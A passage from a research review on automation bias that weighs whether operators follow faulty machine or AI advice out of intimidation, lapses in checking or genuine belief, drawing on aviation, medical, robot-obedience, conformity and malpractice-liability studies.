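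Aviation Today suggested several reasons for this kind of behaviour. People save effort, they work less hard when they share a job, and they feel less responsible for it. They also conform to authority figures, and a computer can seem like one, made more intimidating by the belief that it is cleverer than they are. This is almost exactly the presumption reading, and it was printed eight years after ICAO's circular. The magazine also suggested self-doubt as a reason, since a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he has missed something before he suspects the software. Both ideas are plausible, but the false fire experiment did not test either of them.

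### Students with perfect gauges

Skitka and Mosier's best-known experiment had a comparison group. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka described how 80 students each sat in a cubicle and used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on a symbol for their aircraft. This tracking task never stopped and took more of their attention than anything else. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone.

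Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which displayed a message when something needed a response and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that this aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong recommendation for six others.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
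|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events that it did not announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Intimidation played no part in these misses, because the aid had given no advice to overrule. The aid had made its users less watchful, although they still did better overall than the students without it.

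Students followed the aid's wrong instructions about 65 per cent of the time, and only one student resisted all six. The gauges were never wrong, so any instruction that conflicted with them had to be mistaken. All the students with the aid remembered afterwards that the gauges were accurate. On average they underestimated the aid, thinking it gave the right instruction 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. A student who compared a wrong instruction with the gauge therefore had no good reason to believe the instruction.

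Two other explanations for compliance also fit badly. The experimenter had moved to a separate station, so nobody was beside the student to disapprove. Lost skill can't have mattered much, because the job was to press a labelled button, and students without the aid did it well enough.

The most likely explanation is that the students often followed a message without checking the gauges or the map. They also had a continuous joystick task, and following the messages, which were usually right, left them more attention for it. They did check the other instruments some of the time, since they responded to more than half of the events that the aid did not announce. But the experiment did not record whether a student had looked at the instruments before following a wrong instruction, so some may have seen the conflict and complied anyway.

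Skitka also compared students' errors with their questionnaire answers. Students who thought the aid had improved their accuracy followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59), as did those who said it let them off-load responsibility (0.66). Those who thought the aid gave more bad instructions followed fewer of them (−0.44), although the report's text describes this last result backwards, as if the people who trusted the aid most had made the fewest errors.

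The correlations between trust and errors may have arisen because students who did not check the gauges came to think well of the aid, rather than because trust caused the errors. The students answered the questionnaire after the trials, and those who never compared the messages with the gauges could not have found out how often the aid was wrong. The questionnaire had no item on whether students felt that the aid outranked them, or whether they had doubted a message when they obeyed it.

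### Company and accountability

Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, used much the same task to test whether a second person would catch what the first one missed. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the others formed 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot held the joystick and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the display and worked through a sheet of two-digit multiplications.

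The pairs did no better than the individuals. Across the whole experiment, students followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events.

Having a partner made no difference, which is some evidence against social pressure as the cause. In Asch's and Milgram's experiments, people resisted far more often once someone beside them objected. If the students had been spotting the aid's mistakes but lacked the nerve to act, a partner who had also spotted them should have helped. The result suggests that neither of them was looking. However, the co-pilots were busy with their sums, and some may have noticed a mistake and said nothing. Skitka counted errors and did not analyse what the partners said to each other.

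In the same experiment, some students were told only that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. The second group had been given official permission, and even an order, to distrust the aid, but they did not follow significantly fewer wrong instructions. That order should have made checking easier for anyone who felt it was not their place to question the machine.

Making people accountable for their performance had mixed results. In the simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful pilots. The effect was clearer among students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), who made fewer errors when they had to answer for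 their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Fear of blame should produce the opposite result if people expect more blame for overriding a machine than for obeying it. But these students were held accountable for being right, whereas airlines and hospitals may well hold staff accountable for departing from procedure.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed the missed events to lapses in vigilance, and compliance with wrong advice to a combination of overlooking information and believing that the aid's judgement was superior. That belief comes closer to the presumption reading than anything else in this group of studies. But someone who believes the aid is probably right can follow it without being intimidated.

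### Commands and status displays

If machines can have authority, an aid that gives commands should have more of it than one that only reports a problem. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared these two kinds of aid in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, with 27 pilots who each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that reported the icing problem but not how to respond, and nine had a command display that displayed instructions for responding. Correct diagnosis matters because ice on the wing and ice on the tail cause stalls that require nearly opposite responses.

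Both displays helped pilots when the information was accurate, but pilots who received inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid. The loss was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

Commands misled pilots more than status information did, which could be an effect of authority. It could equally be because a pilot with a status display still has to work out what to do, and so has another chance to notice that the aircraft is not behaving as the display implies, while a pilot with a command can skip that step. The greater harm in unfamiliar conditions also suggests that pilots relied more on the aid when they knew less themselves, which is informational influence. Performance scores do not distinguish between these explanations or show how many pilots noticed the mismatch.

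### People who checked and still complied

The studies so far leave open whether people who complied wrongly had seen the contrary evidence. Skitka tried to settle this by giving people the evidence directly. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined being pilots who had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The flight computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose between the engines 18 times, as the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges varied between 50 and 90 per cent.

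On average, people favoured the computer and the gauges about equally, scoring 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer). They should have favoured the computer if people discount gauges because a computer contradicts them. People mostly chose whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equally good. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor also gave averages close to zero. Skitka concluded that people in the joystick experiments had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and dismissing what they saw.

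The inference is reasonable but goes a little too far. Unlike pilots in an emergency, the students knew the exact reliability of both sources, had no other task and were in no danger, so most of what might intimidate someone was missing. The scenarios show that students have no general preference for computers over gauges when they calmly compare the two, but some participants in the joystick experiments may still have looked at the gauge and obeyed the message anyway.

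The averages also hide differences between people. In the aircraft scenario, the students fell into two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. Students who were more closed-minded tended to lean towards the computer, but the correlation was weak (0.26), and personality predicted little across the three scenarios.

The other two scenarios showed a different bias, towards acting on an alarm whichever source it came from. Sixty-one students imagined themselves in charge of a reactor. Either the computer or the gauges indicated that the core was overheating, while the other source showed nothing wrong. Students sided with the computer about 68 per cent of the time when it recommended a shutdown, and with the gauges about 69 per cent of the time when they indicated overheating.

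This complicates the older results, because a false fire message also prompts people to act. Some of the pilots who shut down the engine might have done the same if a conventional dial had given a false reading. A preference for acting is also not always a mistake. The reactor students preferred a shutdown most strongly when ignoring a real fault could release radioactivity. In that case, shutting down is the better choice even for someone who thinks the alarm is probably false, because a release would do much more harm than an unnecessary shutdown.

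Günzler and Manzey, in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, describe a related pattern among people who can check an alarm against the raw data. They will comply with an alarm while still slightly uncertain, but they want to remove the uncertainty before they contradict one. A person who is 90 per cent sure that an alarm is real acts on it, whereas one who is 90 per cent sure that it is false goes on checking. (The percentages are only an illustration.)

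People require stronger evidence before they overrule a machine, and this is perhaps the experimental finding here that comes closest to what ICAO described. The paper's title suggests two possible causes, the perceived risk and a general bias towards acting on alarms, neither of which requires people to be in awe of the machine.

Other experiments recorded what people looked at. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin built a simulation of a life-support system that ran by itself until something broke. An automated aid then diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis against the system's readings before accepting it, and the experimenters could see how thoroughly they did so. In the group's early studies, between 20 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

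Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used this method in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* to distinguish people who had not checked the aid's advice from people who had checked it and still complied. They identified three ways people ended up making a wrong repair. Some skipped readings they needed. Others looked at the right readings without taking them in. And some seem to have noticed the contradiction but discounted it in favour of the aid.

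Skitka's conclusion that people simply fail to check is therefore incomplete, since some people check and still comply. But even these people may not have complied despite doubt. Some looked at the readings without taking them in, so they had no doubts, while others who discounted the readings had either changed their minds or never believed the readings.

This classification does not identify intimidated operators. A participant might open every reading, decide that the diagnosis was probably wrong, and still order the recommended repair because contradicting the aid felt too risky. The record of readings would look the same as for a participant who had explained the contradiction away. Any intimidated operators in these experiments would be among the people who checked fully and still complied.

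Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on the same kind of task. During training, some saw the aid miss faults, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen it miss faults watched more carefully for faults the aid did not announce, and missed fewer of them. But they checked its diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and accepted just as many wrong ones.

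The sample is small, but the result doesn't fit well with the idea that people defer to a machine because of its general standing. Seeing a superior fail at one task would probably weaken his authority in others. These participants seem to have learned only that the alarm was unreliable, and to have kept trusting the diagnosis.

### Wrong advice from AI

Medicine has replaced aviation as the main setting for these experiments. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the suggestions. Newer studies use language models as well as image classifiers, and a language model can output an argument along with its answer.

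*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a course in using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the other half.

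The doctors almost certainly looked at the contrary evidence, since it was in the case descriptions. But they needed medical judgement to notice that it contradicted the recommendation, which makes this a harder test than comparing a message with a gauge. The comparison group also received good advice, whereas Skitka's received none, so some of the gap between the groups may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of faulty advice. Doctors who missed a diagnosis after a faulty recommendation were not deferring to it if they would have missed the diagnosis without advice.

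*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 28 trained pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first on their own and then with advice from an AI system. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of cases they abandoned a correct estimate after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it seems to have made them more severe.

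These pathologists had looked and judged correctly before they changed their answers. But percentages of tumour cells are hard to judge by eye, and a specialist who is unsure between 30 and 40 per cent can move towards the AI's figure without feeling any pressure. The 7 per cent therefore combines persuasion with any reluctance to disagree, in unknown proportions. The figure may also be lower than it would be in practice, because the specialists committed to an answer first, as Deutsch and Gerard's students did by writing theirs down.

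The most direct evidence about what people believed comes from Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. Participants could consult an AI assistant, but they didn't know that the researchers had set it to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly, at random.

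People consulted the assistant on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without the assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of the AI's answer with little scrutiny. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their performance but did not eliminate the effect.

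Access to the assistant also made people more confident in their answers, even though half of its answers could be wrong. People who obey a machine they suspect is mistaken should, if anything, be less confident in the result, so the increase suggests that most of those who adopted a wrong answer believed it. Because the increase is an average, a minority may still have doubted the AI's answer and given it anyway.

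The participants were also answering puzzles online, where nobody was watching and disagreeing with the assistant carried no penalty. The experiment therefore clearly shows that a machine can mislead people without any social pressure, but it is a poor test of what the same people would do at work, with a manager who had bought the assistant and expected them to use it.

### How much is left for intimidation

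| Experiment | Looked? | Noticed the conflict? | Judged the advice wrong? | Overrode it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues, false fire | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not | Almost never |
| Skitka, students with gauges | Often not, probably | Often not, probably | Unknown | About 35 per cent of the time |
| Skitka, aircraft scenario | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | When the gauges were more reliable | Usually, when the gauges were more reliable |
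| Sarter and Schroeder, icing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Wrong commands did more harm than wrong status reports |
| Manzey and colleagues, those who complied | Some fully, some not | Some | Apparently not | No |
| Qazi and colleagues, doctors | Very probably | Unknown | Unknown | Less accurate with planted errors |
| Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists | Yes | Probably | Unknown at the final answer | Not in the 7 per cent who gave up a correct answer |
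| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | Varied | Varied | Mostly not, judging by confidence | Often not |

Any evidence of intimidation would be in the fourth column, but none of these experiments clearly establishes that people thought the advice was wrong and followed it anyway. We therefore cannot calculate what percentage complied for reasons other than failing to check or coming to believe the advice. That percentage could be zero in several of the studies. In the Berlin simulation, it can be no larger than the share who checked everything and still complied, which also includes people who looked at the information without taking it in and people who were persuaded by the advice.

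Intimidation probably plays a small part in these settings. Ordering students to check the aid did not significantly reduce the number of wrong instructions they followed. It should have done so if they had been noticing the mistakes and lacked only permission to act. Students who had both sources in front of them did not favour the computer. The people who adopted wrong answers to puzzles mostly seem to have believed them. The strongest evidence for intimidation is the pilots' statement that a fire message alone did not justify a shutdown, but their false memories could also explain it.

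"In these settings" is a large qualification, however. In most of the experiments, people had to look for the contrary evidence while their attention was on another task. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)*, a review of this research, links complacency to that situation, in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In such experiments, many people will not look at the evidence, and very few will look, doubt the automation and hesitate to overrule it. ICAO's captain differs because he is already looking at the airspeed.

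The experiments also did not test the causes that ICAO proposed. None of them put pilots under pressure from management or compared people who had lost their manual skills with people who had kept them. The students tested in cubicles had no reason to fear overriding the automation, and they could do it by pressing a different button.

Alberdi (2009) objected to the term "over-reliance" on similar grounds. The word implies a cause, and people who use it tend to turn to training or new procedures, which do not address every reason someone might make a mistake when a computer is helping them. "Intimidation" implies a cause even more strongly.

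## Experiments on machine authority, conformity and blame

In most experiments with faulty advice, people worked at a screen without social pressure to agree. Other researchers have added that pressure deliberately. They have had robots give orders, seated people among robots that all gave the same wrong answer, and asked members of the public how they would judge a doctor who overruled an AI system. These studies come closest to testing whether people feel presumptuous when they disagree with a machine, although few participants were trained operators.

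### Following a robot that had failed

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot that had already guided them badly. Georgia Tech, which ran the experiment, reported in its news release *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* that 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it. With some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one. With several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

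While the volunteers sat in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteers opened the door and found the robot lit up in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which was marked with exit signs.

In the main experiment, all 26 volunteers followed the robot, though half had watched it perform poorly minutes earlier. Robinette had expected the opposite. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

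The researchers suggested that the robot may have become an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency, but this was an interpretation of the behaviour they had recorded. Alan Wagner, one of the team, offered a simpler explanation, that people seem to believe these systems know more than they really do and never make mistakes. People who believe this would follow the robot without having to suppress any doubts. The robot's earlier failure was also rather weak evidence against it, since a robot that takes a roundabout route to a meeting room may still be able to guide people to a fire exit.

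The volunteers may also have trusted the experimenters, with the robot's own authority hardly mattering. The researchers had asked them to follow this robot, and somebody had evidently left it in the hallway. They could reasonably assume that a university would not let it lead them into a fire, or guess that the smoke was part of the study. People still followed the robot after the experimenter said it had broken down, but this is weak evidence against the explanation. The robot was plainly working when they opened the door, and they may have supposed that someone had fixed it.

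People were much less forgiving in computer simulations. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) reported that a single mistake had caused a large loss of trust in their past experiments. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, the robot could regain trust by apologising, promising to do better or giving people more reasons to trust it, but only if it did so when it next asked them to trust it. People would presumably have kept following a machine they regarded as a superior even without an apology. The staged fire added smoke, noise, a physical robot and a research team nearby, and it is hard to know which of these made people so compliant.

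*Overtrust of robots* had no human guide for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have followed a fire warden more or less readily than a robot. A later experiment, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), exposed 112 unsuspecting people to a smoke alarm, and about 95 per cent followed a robot to a more distant and less familiar exit. Because the robot still led them to an exit, the people who followed it were not necessarily overriding private doubts.

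### Told to carry on

A laboratory at the University of Manitoba came closer to Milgram's design in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, using a boring task instead of electric shocks. According to Discover's *Apparently we all welcome our new robot overlords*, participants had to rename hundreds of image files on the instructions of either a 27-year-old man or a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, both called Jim. The lab concluded that, at the very least, a robot can pressure people into continuing a highly tedious task.

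In *Please continue, we need more data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) ran a series of experiments comparing a robot in charge with a human in charge, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. About half of the participants kept working for the robot even after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers detected no effect of the robot's body or apparent autonomy, and thought its perceived authority might matter more.

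This experiment can show a gap between what people wanted to do and what they did, which experiments on machine advice rarely can. It is probably the best evidence that people sometimes find it hard to defy a machine. But it does not show automation intimidation, because the participants did not have to decide whether the robot was mistaken. They presumably objected because the work was dull.

A strong alternative explanation is that participants obeyed because they trusted the experimenter, or at least did not want to let the experimenter down. The robot was running a session that a university had organised and the participants had agreed to attend. If participants were obeying the people behind the robot, they should have found it harder to defy a remote-controlled robot that a person was visibly operating. Geiskkovitch and colleagues did not find that, but failing to detect a difference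 is weak evidence that none exists, and the researchers were responsible for both robots.

### Outvoted by robots

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, had sixty adults do Asch's line-judging task alone, with three human confederates, or with three small humanoid robots. Everyone answered aloud. Wrong answers from the human confederates made the adults less accurate, and 83 per cent of the adults' incorrect answers in that condition matched the confederates'. The robots had no detectable effect.

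The presumption reading does not easily explain why adults conformed to people but not to machines on the same task. Vollmer and colleagues took this result as evidence against the strongest form of Reeves and Nass's theory, in which everyone automatically treats computers as social beings. Any politeness adults show towards machines did not extend to giving an answer they could see was wrong.

Children behaved differently. Forty-three of them, aged seven to nine, did the task either alone or with the robots. Those with the robots were less accurate when the robots were wrong, and 74 per cent of their mistakes on those trials matched the robots' answer. The study recorded only spoken answers, so some of these children may have believed the robots. No children did the task with human peers, so the study cannot show whether other children would have influenced them more.

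Vollmer and colleagues acknowledged that the children may have conformed because an adult, the experimenter, had given the robots authority. They argued that this would still be peer pressure, since robots usually belong to somebody and may act as proxies for their owners. That is a fair description of many workplaces, but it means that the robots' authority comes from people.

Two earlier attempts to repeat Asch's experiment with robots had found no conformity, perhaps because the robots were so obviously wrong. Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, therefore used a task with no clear answer, adapted from the card game Dixit. Each of 30 participants chose which of six whimsical drawings best fitted a word such as "irony", while three snowman-shaped toy robots, 15 centimetres tall, appeared to do the same.

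Participants entered a first choice privately on a tablet. Half of them then saw how many players had chosen each card, without names. Everybody could change their choice before a shared screen showed all the final choices with names. In six of the 20 rounds, the three robots all chose a reasonable card that differed from the participant's. In these rounds, participants who saw the counts switched to the robots' card 29 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent of the time for those who did not.

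Participants gave their first answer in private, which shows what they thought before they knew what the robots had chosen. Most Asch-style experiments cannot show this. But participants always gave their final answer in public, so the experiment cannot fully separate those who changed their minds from those who did not want to stand out.

Most of the other evidence suggests that people changed their minds. When Salomons and colleagues asked those who had seen the robots' choices why they switched, 69 per cent mentioned the robots' intelligence or strength in numbers, and none mentioned peer pressure. One wrote, "I wasn't sure and they all seemed sure". In one of the six rounds, every participant initially picked the same card, so the answer was probably clearer than usual. Nobody switched in that round.

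Participants also lost trust in the robots quickly. After following the robots and finding them right, they followed them again in the next such round 55 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent after finding them wrong. People treat a source of information this way, whereas a boss generally keeps their authority after one mistake. The experimenter had also left the room before the game began, which makes it less likely that participants were deferring to a person.

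Unusually, Salomons and colleagues asked participants directly how much pressure they felt. They reported that people who saw the robots' choices felt more pressure, and that those who felt more pressure switched answers more often (a correlation of 0.63). The paper describes a scale from 1 for "agree" to 5 for "disagree", on which the higher scores of the group that saw the robots' choices would mean less pressure, but the labels are presumably reversed. A third of the participants who never saw the robots' first choices still said they had changed an answer because of the robots, so people's explanations of their own switching are not very reliable.

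Salomons, Sebo and colleagues (2021), from the same laboratory, went further in *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, concluding that robots cause both normative and informational conformity. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, objected that Vollmer and colleagues had set one person against a group made up only of robots, although a robot is more likely to be outnumbered by people. They reported that a social robot can induce normative conformity in adults after all.

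A mixed group of people and robots is closer to a cockpit, but the other people can disapprove too, so the pressure to conform may not come from the robot. None of these conformity studies tested trained operators on equipment they used at work. The participants were mostly students, other local volunteers or schoolchildren, and the machines were toys and small humanoids with no record of being right.

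### Speaking up in intensive care

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, studied people who already knew the machine they were using. They observed 180 doctors and nurses from a Swiss teaching hospital, in 45 teams of four, as each team treated a mannequin with a simulated life-threatening condition. The AI agent was a ventilator that continuously adjusted the patient's breathing support. Everyone had worked with it for at least six months, and the average was nearly three years.

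Coders noted each time someone in the videos consulted the ventilator, asked a colleague for information, proposed a diagnosis or spoke up. "Speaking up" meant voicing doubt about what a teammate was saying or doing, or contradicting it. The researchers checked which behaviour tended to follow each of these. In the better-performing half of the teams, people spoke up more often than chance would predict straight after consulting the ventilator. The weaker half showed no significant pattern. After asking a colleague for information, people in both halves spoke up less often than expected, although in the weaker half this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

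Bienefeld and colleagues suggested that people may feel more comfortable voicing a doubt when it rests on information from a machine. If so, the ventilator works like the truthful partner in Asch's experiments, and a junior nurse who disagrees with a consultant can point to the breathing waveform instead of relying on her own opinion. This would be nearly the reverse of automation intimidation. But it could also make the machine harder to overrule, since a doctor who disagrees with the ventilator may have to contradict both its display and a colleague who is citing it.

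Other explanations are possible. Questions to colleagues may come in runs, which would leave little room for a contradiction right after one. People who study the ventilator's data may also notice more problems and speak up more for that reason, even if they were never afraid to. The study was observational and did not measure whether the staff felt under pressure.

The study also did not count how often anyone overruled the ventilator. Its category for consulting the ventilator included looking through the machine's data, "often combined with adjusting certain ventilation parameters", so that category may include some overrides. The participants were among the best qualified in any of the experiments on machine authority, but the disagreement the study recorded was with people.

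### Blame for overruling AI

Operators who fear blame have more reason to obey a machine if other people do judge overrides more harshly than compliance. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* In March 2020, they asked roughly 2,000 US adults to imagine a malpractice case. A doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer consults an AI system that the hospital routinely uses. The system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. Each participant read one of the four combinations, all of which ended with the treatment harming the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision.

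*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with US and German adults. It also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas US courts use juries.

| What the doctor gave, and what the AI system had recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
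|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as recommended | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the recommendation | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, as recommended | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the recommendation | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.)

The first two rows describe doctors who gave the same dose with the same bad result, and differ only in whether the AI system had recommended it. In 2020 the system's agreement improved the doctor's rating by 1.22 points, and by the same amount when the dose was nonstandard. Giving the standard dose improved the rating by only 0.68 points. So people judged doctors more harshly for going against a computer's advice, and this mattered more to them than a departure from normal practice.

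Tobia and colleagues expected the legal incentive to accept AI advice to grow as AI became more common. But in the 2023 replication with US adults, the system's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier effect. The two surveys used different samples, so attitudes may have changed less than this suggests, but the replication shows no sign that the penalty for overriding is growing.

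Whether a doctor should accept or reject a recommendation depends on what the system recommends. Rejecting advice to give the standard dose lowered the doctor's rating by 1.90 points in 2020 and by 0.71 among US adults in 2023. If each point below 7 counts as a unit of blame (a crude assumption), a doctor who wanted only to minimise blame should have been about 72 per cent sure that the advice was wrong before rejecting it in 2020, and about 59 per cent sure in 2023. But the doctor who rejected this advice also chose on her own to give five times the normal dose, and some of the blame must be for that.

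When the system recommended the unusual dose, the penalty for rejecting it was small or absent. Participants in Tobia and colleagues' study judged accepting slightly more reasonable, and Tacconelli and colleagues found the two choices statistically equivalent in all three of their groups. This case is closer to that of ICAO's captain, who would return to standard practice by disconnecting the autothrottle. These results may not carry over to aviation, but if they do, he would have little to fear from a jury.

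A series of studies of radiologists by Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a larger penalty for disagreeing with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first, in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* by AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology. When the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI system had flagged, 72.9 per cent of participants held the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0 per cent when the system had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent.

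The extra blame fell on a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI warning, and participants may reasonably have thought that the warning should have prompted a closer look. These comparisons also don't measure the blame for reporting a false alarm, which a radiologist facing a flagged scan needs to weigh against the blame for dismissing a true one. Reporting a false alarm probably brings less blame, since it may lead only to further tests. If so, a radiologist worried about lawsuits would go along with many flags that she doubted.

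When participants learned that half of the AI system's flags were false alarms, the proportion who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent. They seem to have considered how reliable the system was, and did not expect a radiologist to defer to it regardless.

The number of times the radiologist looked at the scan also affected blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a follow-up study in which the radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI system had flagged. Seventy-five per cent of mock jurors found fault with a radiologist who had looked at the scan only once, after the system flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had looked twice. This suggests that operators can reduce their personal risk when overruling a machine by showing that they checked first, although the second look takes time that the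 AI system was supposed to save. AJMC (2026), a managed-care news outlet, notes that it is unknown whether two readings would also protect a radiologist when the system misses something.

All of these studies measured what third parties think of someone else's decision. Even the German physicians were rating a fictional colleague. Real jurors also hear competing experts and argue with each other, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. An airline or hospital may be harsher or more forgiving than a jury.

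Blame can affect an operator's behaviour only if the operator expects it, and studies of mock jurors cannot show whether operators do. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study, three of 20 professionals worried about the legal implications of not following an AI tool's recommendation. Two saw a legal advantage in the tools, which might improve the record of why a clinician had made a decision.

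## What operators report and what workplace records show

Researchers have surveyed pilots of highly automated airliners since the 1980s. The pilots said little about the situation that ICAO described, mostly because the researchers asked about other things, such as training, workload, boredom and lost flying skill. The most direct accounts of people going along with a machine they doubted come from a child-welfare office.

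### What researchers asked pilots

In the years before ICAO published its circular, researchers telephoned pilots of aircraft such as the Boeing 757 and 767 who had reported incidents to NASA's confidential reporting system. Harry Orlady described the calls in his 1991 article for Flight Safety Foundation. The researchers asked prepared questions, and the calls often lasted more than an hour. They made two rounds of calls about four years apart, and in the second they interviewed 92 pilots from 13 of the 44 US airlines.

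In both rounds, they asked whether keeping up manual flying skills was more of a problem with the new aircraft than with others the pilots had flown. Most pilots in the first round said yes, but four out of five in the second said it was not a problem. That is mildly reassuring if pilots hesitate because they have lost skill. But the question compared aircraft, so a pilot who said the 757 was no worse than other types might still be nervous about flying an approach by hand. About a third of the second group worked for the same airline, which Orlady warned could bias the averages.

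Orlady discussed nearly 30 training issues but reported no question about reluctance to take over. Virtually all the pilots wanted more training in the flight guidance and flight management systems, which fits ICAO's view that poor training was partly to blame for this reluctance. Some also said they had less need to talk, because each pilot could see on the panel what the other had selected. If so, a first officer who changes the captain's selection shows disagreement even without speaking.

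*Pilot Opinions on High Level Flight Deck Automation Issues* (Tenney, Rogers and Pew, 1995), a more abstract NASA survey from four years later, asked 132 pilots of the Airbus A320, Boeing 747-400 and McDonnell Douglas MD-11 what made automation good or trustworthy, how much of it they wanted, and how much attention each component demanded. The pilots liked their automation and would have welcomed more, but were wary of systems that worked entirely on their own. They saw the most promise in systems that shared a task with the pilot.

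Rogers (1995), in *Automation Promises and Concerns for Three Levels of Automation*, also reports on 132 pilots of advanced aircraft. They are almost certainly the same pilots as in the NASA survey, which Rogers co-wrote, so the two papers should not count as separate evidence. In any case, pilots' views on ideal automation do not show what they do when the autothrottle holds the wrong speed.

Earl Wiener, whose 1989 study was the source of ICAO's autoland story, later followed pilots at Continental Airlines as they learned to fly the 757. Flight Safety Foundation's *Transition to Glass* (1999) reports that the pilots had high morale and were less apprehensive than those in earlier field studies, although they worried about losing basic airmanship. Of the 147 pilots whose first questionnaires Wiener and his colleagues analysed, 99 completed all three rounds, the last after about a year of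 flying the aircraft. The third who did not finish may have been less happy.

Continental was also a poor place to look for management pressure during those years. Wiener and his colleagues described a "can do" spirit among the pilots and unusually strong support for the training programme from senior managers.

### The autopilot as a bad copilot

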